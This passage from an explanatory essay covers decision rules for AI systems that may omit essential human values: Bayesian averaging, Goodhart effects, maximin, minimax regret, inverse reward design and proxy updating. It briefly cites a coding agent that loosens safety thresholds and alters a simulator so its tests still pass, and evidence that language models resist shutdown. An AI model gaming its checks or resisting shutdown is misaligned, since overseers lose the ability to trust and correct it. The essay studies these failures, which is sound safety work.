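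Armstrong finds this unsatisfactory, because people probably care about some of the stiff variables. In the next version, true utility is the lowest level among the 105 variables. This is the extreme case of the constant-elasticity formula, with an elasticity of zero, so raising one variable never makes up for a shortfall in another. People certainly care about some of the candidates that are easy to raise, so the agent raises all of these to the same level as the known five. How it treats the stiff variables depends on how many there are. The chance that people care about none of them is 35 per cent if there are ten, 12 per cent if there are 20 and 1.4 per cent if there are 40. When there are few, the agent puts most of its resources into the other variables and bets that the stiff ones do not matter. At about 40, it stops making that bet and treats true utility as the minimum of all 1,005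 variables. As the number of stiff variables rises further, the level it can reach for every variable falls.

Armstrong considers this behaviour much closer to what people would want. But the agent is certain that the lowest variable determines true utility, and is unsure only which variables count. Suppose an agent in the two-good example were also unsure about the shape of the utility function, and took 2 × min(x, y) as the alternative to substitution. It would reserve nothing for y unless its credence in that alternative exceeded 20 per cent.

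In the version with the average, hedging across so many candidates also means that the agent spends about 59 per cent of its budget on variables that nobody cares about. If it knew which 100 mattered, it could raise the average from 1.15 to about 3.0. Wei Dai, commenting on a later post by Armstrong, objects that a powerful system that never resolved its uncertainty could waste resources on an astronomical scale. To prevent this, people would need to be able to shut the system down before it used up most of the resources, and Dai argues that their safety would then depend mostly on this ability. Armstrong replies that people may reasonably accept a known loss to avoid a likely disaster, especially if extra resources matter less to them the more they have.

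### When betting everything on one hypothesis is best

Hedging is not always the right response to uncertainty. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that can move between a left square and a right square, with one square in between. Either each turn spent on the left square is worth 1 and nothing else has value, or the same is true of the right square. The robot cannot learn which hypothesis is correct, and its credence in the left is only 50.1 per cent. It still maximises expected utility by going left and staying there forever.

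Armstrong argues that this is correct. Suppose someone cares only about the right square and does not yet know which hypothesis will get the higher credence. They should prefer a robot that commits to the likelier square over one that alternates, because the alternating robot wastes turns in the middle.

The answer changes if a compromise is available. Suppose a third square is worth 0.7 a turn on the first hypothesis and 0.5 on the second. Its expected value is 0.60, compared with 0.50 for the left square, so the robot goes there. The robot would also go there if the third square were worth 1.5 on the first hypothesis and −0.1 on the second, because its expected value would be 0.70. It would then do harm if the second hypothesis were true.

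Diminishing returns also change the answer. In another version, a turn on a square is worth 1/(ln n + 1), where n is the number of turns the robot has already spent there. Armstrong shows that, as long as the robot discounts the future and neither credence is zero, it will keep returning to both squares forever. But if its credence in the right square is 99 per cent, it will not visit the left one until it has spent more than 10⁴² turns on the right. Returns that diminish this slowly would not protect an unlikely but essential value in any realistic period.

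### Can the other hypotheses outvote the true one?

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that averaging over hypotheses solves the problem. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski points out that a credence sets the rate at which the system trades one hypothesis's score against another's, but does not guarantee any hypothesis a minimum score. Suppose every hypothesis scores outcomes from 0 to 1, and the system's credence in the true one is w. Moving from the best outcome to the worst on the true hypothesis lowers the average score by w, and the other hypotheses can raise it by at most 1 − w. If w is below one half, the gain can exceed the loss, so the system may choose the outcome that is worst by true utility.

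Demski describes a system with equal credence in two goals, making paperclips and making staples. It has no reason to make half of each. It might look for an object that serves as both, but if such an object takes more material, the system will fill the universe with whichever of the two products is more efficient.

Something similar can happen when developers train language models on human feedback. They can train several reward models, which are networks that predict how highly people would rate an output, and average the scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging amounts to ignoring disagreement between the reward models. In its example, eight out of ten reward models score a suspect response highly and two flag it as bad. If the high scores are 1 and the low scores −1, the average is 0.6, so the response still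 looks good. One Bayesian method derived in the paper even raises the score above the average when reward models disagree, and at one setting would give 0.81. The paper recommends lowering the score instead.

In a reply to Demski, Armstrong says that the threshold of one half applies only if true utility is roughly proportional to resources. If utility falls steeply when some key variable runs out, the system will limit how far that variable falls, even if its credence in the true hypothesis is low. The reserved shares support this for the logarithmic and reciprocal hypotheses, but not for the bounded reciprocal, where the system reserves nothing at a credence of 1 per cent even though losing y destroys everything of value. Armstrong's reply works only if the last traces of the value are worth a great deal compared with what could be gained under the other hypotheses.

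Armstrong's later post *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* includes a model in which the same thing can happen. Some variables in the model are necessary, as the existence of conscious minds might be, and letting any one of them fall below zero cancels the value of all the ordinary goods. Suppose that ten of 100 candidate variables are necessary and the agent cannot tell which. Letting one candidate fall below zero then reduces the expected value of the ordinary goods by a tenth, so the agent will let it fall if doing so increases those goods by more than about 11 per cent.

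Demski agrees that a further assumption is needed, but would rather not make one about resources. Demski suggests instead that the hypotheses that keep substantial credence should agree about many things, because they have all had to fit the same evidence about people. It should then be hard to satisfy most of them while completely failing one. Demski is not sure this is enough, because the hypotheses agree mainly about situations like those in which people have given feedback. Some of them may give extremely high scores to other situations, which gives a powerful optimiser reason to pursue those.

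Instead of averaging, Demski also mentions raising each hypothesis's utility to the power of its credence and multiplying the results. A utility of zero on any hypothesis then makes the product zero, so the system never completely sacrifices any hypothesis. In the two-good example, if the system has a 1 per cent credence in the bounded reciprocal, this rule reserves about 2 per cent of resources for y, while the average reserves none. Demski expects the rule to have its own problems. One is that the result depends on where zero lies on each hypothesis's utility scale, much as the bargaining rule for moral theories depends on its disagreement point.

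### Values that no hypothesis contains

Everything so far assumes that one of the system's hypotheses is true. Demski's other main objection is that they may all be false. People may not have a utility function, and if they do, the system may be unable to represent it. A weighted average of flawed objectives is then also flawed, and Demski sees no reason to expect good results from optimising it without limit.

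For omitted values, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem makes this objection precise. The average is also a proxy, because it depends on the attributes that appear in at least one hypothesis and no others. If it rises with each attribute it includes, maximising it drives everything else that people value to its minimum. Adding hypotheses protects more attributes, but not any that are still missing. Neth makes the same point about a set of proxies, which can all miss a feature that nobody can measure.

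*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Dragan and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem in a robot arm that learns from people who push it while it works. Suppose a person pushes the arm because she wants it to stay farther away from her, but none of the robot's hypotheses involves that distance. The robot still treats the push as evidence for one of the objectives it can represent, and learns something she did not intend. This happens because such methods assume that one of the hypotheses is correct. The paper's alternative is for the robot to estimate how relevant each push is to its hypotheses and learn less from pushes that fit poorly. In a user study, this reduced unintended learning. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) notes that methods that treat a designer's stated objective as mere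 evidence of what the designer wants also assume that one of their hypotheses is correct.

Armstrong accepts that the list must include the true hypothesis, and suggests generating it by a process broad enough that people can be confident it misses nothing. *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) gives an example of how a system might protect things people don't think to mention. A robot crosses a room to reach a flag, losing 1 point per turn. If its designers add a penalty of 100 points for running over a baby, it avoids the baby but crushes the vases, which they had forgotten. Suppose they instead present the baby as one example of things worth protecting, and tell the robot that people value about one in six types of object, at 10 points each. The robot then loses 1.7 points on average by crushing an unfamiliar object, so it does so only if that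 saves at least two turns.

The robot can also learn that people underestimate how many things they value. In the example, they first say that they care about one in twelve types of object, then correct this to one in nine and later to one in six. Because they keep revising the figure upwards, the robot raises its own estimate straight to one in three. It now crushes an unfamiliar object only if doing so saves at least four turns. This protects things that nobody has listed, but only because the robot can already recognise an object and knows that crushing it might be bad. It would not protect a value that the robot cannot represent.

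Marklund and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a complete list. In their electricity company example, designers reward a coding agent for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when sensor readings cross a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers could rule out either change once they had thought of it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

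A commenter on Demski's post argues that the list need not contain people's actual values, as long as every plan those values would rule out is also ruled out by at least one hypothesis on the list. This requirement is more realistic, but the system must then reject a plan even if only one hypothesis rules it out. A system that maximises the average score across hypotheses rejects such a plan only if that hypothesis scores it low enough.

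### Credence, direction and shape

Once a value is on the list, a moderate error in its credence does little harm compared with leaving the value out. Suppose the right credence in the reciprocal hypothesis is 1 per cent but the system's is 0.1 per cent. The system reserves 2.2 per cent of resources for y instead of 7 per cent, and its expected gain falls from 0.18 to 0.13. If its credence is one in a million, it has an expected loss of about 3.3. If its credence is zero, it has the full expected loss of 2,500.

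An error of this kind can come from the system's initial credences, for example if they favour simple hypotheses and true utility is complicated. The *AISC team report*, by a group at the research programme AI Safety Camp, concludes that maximising expected utility is the best policy for a system with ideal beliefs about people's values. Real systems lack such beliefs, so they maximise an average based on estimated credences. This average is a proxy for the one they ought to maximise, so Goodhart's law applies again, this time to the average. The group suspects that adding further levels of uncertainty would not help.

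The system also needs some idea of whether people want more or less of each variable. If it considers both equally likely, and the possible benefits and harms are proportional to the change, they cancel and the variable has no influence, as in *All I know is Goodhart*. Steep losses remove this difficulty. Suppose z is the change in some variable since the system started, and true utility contains either −e^−z or −e^z, with equal credence. The average of the two is highest when z is zero, so the system leaves the variable where it is, even though it doesn't know which direction people prefer.

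The shape of the loss therefore matters most, and mistakes about it can lead to large losses. Suppose the reciprocal hypothesis is true, but the system gives a 1 per cent credence to the square-root hypothesis instead. It reserves 0.04 per cent of resources for y, and the loss is about 610, compared with 2.8 if it had given the same credence to the reciprocal hypothesis. Armstrong's later post describes a similar mistake, in which a system treats a variable as an ordinary good when very low levels of it are disastrous. If the true loss is e^−v, lowering v to −10 produces a loss of about 22,000, but the system counts it as only 10.

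Human feedback in its usual form is a poor guide to the shape. Hahami and colleagues point out that standard reward-model training records only which of two outputs a person preferred, so a preference held with 51 per cent confidence counts the same as one held with 99 per cent. They recommend training on the degrees of confidence. But even very precise comparisons would mostly concern situations people have experienced, in which y is not close to running out. The designers would have to supply the rest of the shape themselves, as Armstrong did by choosing a minimum.

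## What would designing for the worst case require?

A system that averages over hypotheses protects an omitted value only if its credences and its estimate of the loss are roughly right. Designers who trust neither could judge each option by its worst case instead, which requires a list of hypotheses but no credences.

### Two worst-case rules

Designers who use maximin find each option's lowest utility under any hypothesis on their list, and choose the option whose lowest utility is highest. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a similar rule in 1989 for people who cannot settle on one probability for each event. Such people calculate an option's expected utility with every set of probabilities they consider reasonable, and judge the option by the lowest result. Maximin over utility functions is the extreme case of this rule, in which designers treat every credence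 from 0 to 100 per cent as reasonable.

Under minimax regret, which Savage discussed in 1951, designers choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret under a hypothesis is how far it falls short of the best available option if that hypothesis is true.

Suppose true utility in the two-good example is either x + 0.5y or ½ ln x + ½ ln y, and designers can stop the system at any split of the resources. The table compares the rules, with changes measured from the initial equal split.

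| Rule | Share kept for y | Gain if substitutes | Loss if logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, 4% credence in logarithmic | 4% | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| Gilboa and Schmeidler, credence between 1% and 10% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Minimax regret | 26% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Maximin | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Maximin keeps half of the resources for y even if the designers are 99.99 per cent sure that the goods are substitutes. The substitution function is positive at every split and the logarithmic one is negative, so the logarithmic case is always worse. Maximin therefore chooses the best split for that case, which is an equal one. Minimax regret also ignores credences, but it counts forgone gains. Keeping 26 per cent for y falls 0.13 short of the best option under either hypothesis, and any other split falls further short under one of them.

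The minimax-regret share for y depends little on how steeply the loss grows. It is 26 per cent if the alternative to substitution is the square-root hypothesis and 32 per cent if it is the reciprocal one. These functions differ enormously when y is nearly gone, but both shares keep y well above that level. By contrast, the share that maximises expected utility at a 1 per cent credence is more than a hundred times larger under the reciprocal hypothesis than under the square-root one.

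However, minimax regret can change its recommendation because of an option that nobody would choose. Suppose designers discover a reckless design that is worth 3 if the goods are substitutes but causes a loss of 1,000 if the logarithmic hypothesis is true. They would reject it under this rule, but its existence adds 2 to the regret of every other option if the goods are substitutes, so the share kept for y falls from 26 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

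### When every change is too risky

Maximin requires the hypotheses to have a common zero as well as a common unit. Adding 10 to the logarithmic function doesn't change anyone's choices between gambles, but it makes that function higher than the substitution function at every split that leaves at least one millionth for y. Substitution then becomes the worst case, and maximin reduces y to one millionth.

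The natural remedy is to set utility to zero at the status quo under every hypothesis, so that only changes count. In this example, maximin then rules out any move away from the equal split, because moving towards x is a loss if the logarithmic hypothesis is true and moving towards y is a loss under both hypotheses. The system has to stay off, however small the loss and however large the gain might be under the substitution hypothesis. This is more extreme than fanaticism, in which an unlikely loss determines the choice only if it is large enough.

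Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach the same result. A system could increase its proxy score by raising an included attribute by a tiny amount while lowering an omitted one by a huge amount, so the maximin solution is to switch the system off immediately. They call this "unsatisfying and unsurprising", and go on to assume that the system reduces an omitted attribute only in order to raise an included one.

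If losses are unlimited, maximin may be unable to rank the options. Suppose one design has a one-in-a-million chance of eliminating y completely and another has a 99 per cent chance. Under the logarithmic hypothesis, both have an expected utility of minus infinity, so maximin ranks them equally. If leaving the system off also carries some chance of complete loss, all three options tie and the rule gives no guidance. Minimax regret fails too, because the difference between two infinite losses is undefined.

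Maximin on changes can still allow the system to act. If the system can expand the total from one unit to ten, holding y at 0.5 and giving the rest to x improves on the status quo under every hypothesis. Even if the goods are perfect substitutes, this allocation gives up only 0.25 of a possible gain of 9.25. The worst-case rules are most restrictive when one good can grow only if another shrinks.

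### Is maximin too pessimistic?

The economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known example against maximin in the 1970s. Someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but the Chicago job requires a flight. The worst possible outcome is dying in a plane crash, so maximin recommends the dull job, even though a crash is extremely unlikely. *Super-Nash Performance* (2019), a paper on game theory, also considers maximin too pessimistic and adds that maximin does not address how a society should use limited resources. Money spent on the worst case could save more lives if it went to medical research.

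The same paper notes that the statistician Abraham Wald modelled nature as an opponent trying to minimise the decision-maker's payoff. Maximin makes sense against such an opponent, but designers dealing with human values do not face one, because whether y is essential does not depend on the design they choose.

The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin only for situations in which people have little basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gaining more than the guaranteed minimum, and could hardly accept some outcomes of the other options. Researchers call the first condition deep uncertainty. Eker and Kwakkel (2018) describe a less rigid approach to it, robust decision making, in which analysts test options against a large set of scenarios regardless of how likely each one is. They then study the trade-offs and revise the options, instead of automatically choosing the one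 with the best worst case.

Omitted values meet these conditions only in part. Surveys and thought experiments give designers some evidence about whether a value is essential, but not for levels near its floor. The status quo may be an acceptable minimum for a system that ranks videos, but not for one that might cure a fatal disease. Designers who can narrow their credence to a range have a better option than maximin. If the range is 1 to 10 per cent, designers who follow Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule keep 10 per cent for y and still achieve four fifths of the gain.

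### Robots that avoid the unknown

Several research groups have built worst-case reasoning into AI systems. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a stated reward function as evidence of what the designer wants. In its example, a designer tests a robot on maps of dirt and grass and forgets that lava exists. A reward function that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps as one that does not, so the robot treats both as possible. It samples many such functions and picks the path that does best under the worst of them. If it maximised the average instead, it would act as if it were certain that the average function was correct.

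In the test, the training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the new maps included 5 per cent lava. The worst-case planner entered lava less often than a robot that took the stated reward literally. This held even when the planner had no lava detector and saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers. The planner did worse when it first had to classify each square as one of the familiar terrains, because this hid some of the evidence that lava was different.

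This design also needs a common zero for the sampled reward functions. If the robot has two actions and the designers happen to describe the second by a list of zeros, its reward is zero under every sampled function. The robot then picks it unless the first action is better under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. Setting the starting state's reward to zero makes the robot tend to stay where it is when it is very uncertain. Setting the reward for average conditions on the training maps to zero worked best, probably because the new maps were similar to the training maps. The researchers expect the right choice to vary.

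The planner avoids anything unfamiliar, including good things such as a pot of gold. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) compares using the worst of 100 sampled reward functions with subtracting a penalty for variance. The variance penalty also lowers the score of an option that might be unexpectedly good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should ask the designer about such cases.

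In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) worked out which questions a robot should ask. Their robot has to turn off a switch. The shortest route would dirty a carpet, and the others involve moving boxes or opening a door. The robot may not disturb anything unless it knows the user doesn't mind, so it treats every unknown feature as locked. It can ask about a limited number of features.

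The robot first discards features that no best route would disturb, whatever the user's answers. In the example, this removes one box and one door. For each remaining set of questions, it finds the answers under which that set falls furthest short of another set. It then chooses the set whose largest shortfall is smallest.

Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a grid of 36 squares with ten randomly placed carpets. Their method always found a minimax-regret question, and was much faster than an exhaustive search. A simpler method that adds features one at a time did about as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets. The gap between the two methods was widest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets.

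Every grid had a route without carpets, so the robot always had a safe plan to fall back on. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers robots that start without a known safe plan. It aims to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible. In both papers the robot can already list the features that might matter. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers agents unaware of their side effects, such as one that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. It proposes letting them learn from users' feedback, or changing their surroundings to reduce the harm.

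### Softer versions of maximin

A system with several objectives can give extra weight to the one that is doing worst without ignoring the others. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes smooth versions of the maximum and minimum of several scores. One way to compute a soft minimum is to average the scores with weights that shrink exponentially as a score rises. If a score of s has weight e^−s, scores of 1 and 3 combine to 1.24, while their ordinary average is 2. But this formula can penalise improvement. If the second score rises from 3 to 10, the result falls to 1.00, because the higher score now has almost no weight.

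*Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) starts from loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than an equal gain. Its most successful function treats gains logarithmically and losses exponentially. In a simple version, a gain of 3 counts as ln 4, or about 1.4, and a loss of 3 counts as 1 − e³, or about −19. The system adds these values across objectives, so a gain on one rarely makes up for a large loss on another.

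This function learned faster on three of four test tasks than a leading method that sets a threshold for an objective representing safety. Smith and colleagues later published a journal version, *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (2023).

Loss aversion can also prevent any change. If the objectives in the two-good example are the changes in x and y, moving 0.1 of the resources from y to x counts as a gain of 0.095 and a loss of 0.105. Larger moves are worse, so the simple version would leave the split unchanged. Both soft rules also require someone to have already made the omitted good an objective.

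### Training on the situations with most regret

A system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. For example, a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner may learn to go to the corner and ignore cheese elsewhere, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues train the mouse against an adversary that selects mazes where its score falls furthest short of the best possible. A mouse that just goes to the corner scores badly when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing such mazes until the mouse learns to look for the cheese.

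They prove that if training comes within some tolerance of the minimax-regret optimum, the mouse's average score will be within that tolerance of the best possible, whatever mix of mazes it later faces. Training for the highest average score has no such guarantee. If mazes that distinguish the two goals are rare enough in training, a mouse that always goes to the corner can be almost optimal there.

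In two of the three kinds of maze tested, ordinary training required about 10 per cent of the training mazes to reveal the difference, and in the third about 1 per cent. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1 per cent. The strongest one, which had access to exact regrets, performed well in all three kinds even when only one maze in 100,000 revealed the difference. But exact regrets are not normally available, and when the same method had to estimate them, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complicated maze, where the mouse collects keys to open chests.

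Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried maximin, with an adversary that selects the mazes where the mouse scores lowest. In the corner maze, about 80 per cent of the mazes it selected were impossible to solve, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary training mazes. The mouse could learn nothing from the impossible mazes and did not become good at any kind of maze. An impossible maze has the lowest possible score but no regret, because no mouse could have scored higher. This failure is a strong practical reason to prefer minimax regret when some bad outcomes are unavoidable.

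The worst case in these experiments is taken over mazes, and the reward for finding cheese is correct in every maze. The method therefore helps a system learn a value its reward already includes. If the reward leaves out a value, selecting harder mazes will not reveal it.

### Stopping before the true reward falls

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, allow for errors in the reward itself. They treat a reward function as a list of numbers, one for each action in each state, which gives it a direction in a many-dimensional space. Designers specify the largest angle they think possible between the proxy and the true reward. As training continues, each change in behaviour adds less to the proxy reward. Their method stops training once the proxy reward is rising so slowly that further training would lower the reward under some function within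 that angle.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, with 30,400 combinations of settings and rewards. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases. The rule prevented every such fall, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops optimisation as soon as the reward would fall under one possible reward function, even if it would keep rising under most of the others. They recommend the rule mainly where avoiding such a fall is essential.

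The guarantee depends on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and a catastrophic omission makes that angle large. Suppose the proxy matches the true reward everywhere except in one state, which it scores as zero when the true reward is −250,000. The angle is then close to 90 degrees. Designers who want protection against such an error have to allow for an angle that large, and the rule then stops training almost immediately. If they assume a much smaller angle, they are also assuming that the proxy has no such error.

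### Keeping omitted attributes fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two ways to let people benefit from a system with an incomplete proxy. The first is to keep every omitted attribute at its starting level. If the proxy correctly describes how utility depends on the included attributes when the omitted ones are at those levels, any rise in the proxy is an equal rise in true utility. They acknowledge that it is hard to stop a system from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Existing proposals therefore try to limit changes to the world as a whole, for example by penalising a system for making the world very different from how it would have been without the system.

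Whether such a penalty produces a compromise depends on its shape. Suppose the proxy in the two-good example is x minus a penalty for reducing y. If the penalty is 0.9 for each unit of y lost, the system takes all of y, because each unit taken adds one unit of x. If the penalty is 1.1, the system takes none. A penalty equal to twice the square of the reduction produces a compromise, in which the system stops when y reaches 0.25.

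Designers also have to choose what counts as no change. If a forest is already dying, a system meant to keep its area constant has to intervene, while a system meant to leave the world as it would have been without the system lets the forest die. A system that keeps everything constant might also resist changes that people want.

### Updating the proxy

The second remedy is for people to regularly give the system a new proxy, made up of the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this steadily raises true utility if the system wastes nothing and moves slowly enough between updates. The improvement continues until the attributes that belong in the proxy are no longer clearly more valuable than the next best one.

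Suppose true utility is logarithmic and the world starts with 0.2 of x and 0.8 of y. A small increase in x then adds four times as much utility as the same increase in y, so people tell the system to raise x. If the system moves 0.1 of the resources from y to x between checks, they can stop it at the equal split, which is best. If it moves 0.7 before the first check, only 0.1 of y is left, and utility is lower than at the start.

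Combining the two remedies leads to the best attainable state. Each proxy then covers only the attributes with the highest and lowest marginal value, and the system keeps the others fixed. For example, suppose three equally important goods have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of the resources, and utility is the sum of their logarithms. The system first equalizes the largest and smallest shares, giving each good 0.35. It then equalizes one of these with the 0.3 share, and so on, until each good has a third.

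Neth doubts that people could do this in practice. Which attributes belong in the proxy depends on the state of the world, so people would have to measure every attribute and how much each contributes to true utility. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. They would also have to keep attributes constant even though they may be unable to measure them. Neth still agrees that changing the proxy over time can sometimes prevent harm.

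Neth also discusses a less demanding strategy, which requires people to know only whether things are getting better or worse. They let the system maximise the best proxy they have, stop it when things get worse, and look for a better proxy. This may not lead to the best state, or even to any improvement, because utility might fall from the start. Neth finds the strategy plausible for public policy and for AI, but warns that people may misjudge the cause of a change. For example, a natural disaster could lower utility while the system is helping. By the same reasoning, improvements elsewhere could hide damage the system is doing.

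The warning signs are especially hard to see when the omitted value is essential. If the system in the two-good example starts from an equal split and reduces y to 0.4, utility under the logarithmic hypothesis falls by only 0.02, a tiny part of the eventual loss. People who wait for utility to fall obviously may therefore use up most of the time they have to respond.

### What designers would have to supply

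These designs, like an average over hypotheses, cannot protect an attribute that the system cannot detect. Designers therefore need a list of candidate attributes or a description of the world detailed enough to reflect them. In Lavaland, the test world used by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot could avoid unlabelled lava because lava changed the raw numbers it received. They warn that if the robot saw terrain only as colour values, probably none of the reward functions it could consider would represent the true one well. It is much less clear which measurements would be detailed enough for a value such as autonomy.

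Designers also need a safe baseline, and they should compare each option with it under one hypothesis at a time. Suppose a system moves the world from 0.2 of x and 0.8 of y to 0.4 and 0.6. Utility rises from 0.6 to 0.7 if the goods are substitutes, and from −0.92 to −0.71 if the logarithmic hypothesis is true. If designers compared the worst case for the new state, −0.71, with the best case for the old one, 0.6, they would reject a change that raises utility under both hypotheses.

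Minimax regret still requires a common scale. If designers scale the logarithmic hypothesis down by a factor of a thousand, the share kept for y falls from 26 to 0.4 per cent. Designers could avoid choosing a scale by allowing only changes that make nothing worse under any hypothesis, but this rule is as restrictive as applying maximin to changes.

Setting minimum levels requires neither credences nor a common scale, but designers have to know how much people need of each good. The minimum also applies to a measurement, which is a proxy for the good, so a school that must provide 100 minutes of art a week could meet the requirement by showing films.

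Finally, people need a way to correct the system, and enough time to use it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell stress that the system must not interfere with people changing its proxy. Neth cites some evidence that language models resist being shut down, although it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He considers that problem easier than finding the best proxy for every state. Even a system that always obeys can do lasting harm between checks, since switching it off does not bring back an extinct species. The limit on its speed, the time between checks and the minimum level therefore have to be set together. If people check once a month and the system can use up 0.1 of y in that time, they have to stop it while at least 0.2 is left to be sure of keeping 0.1.
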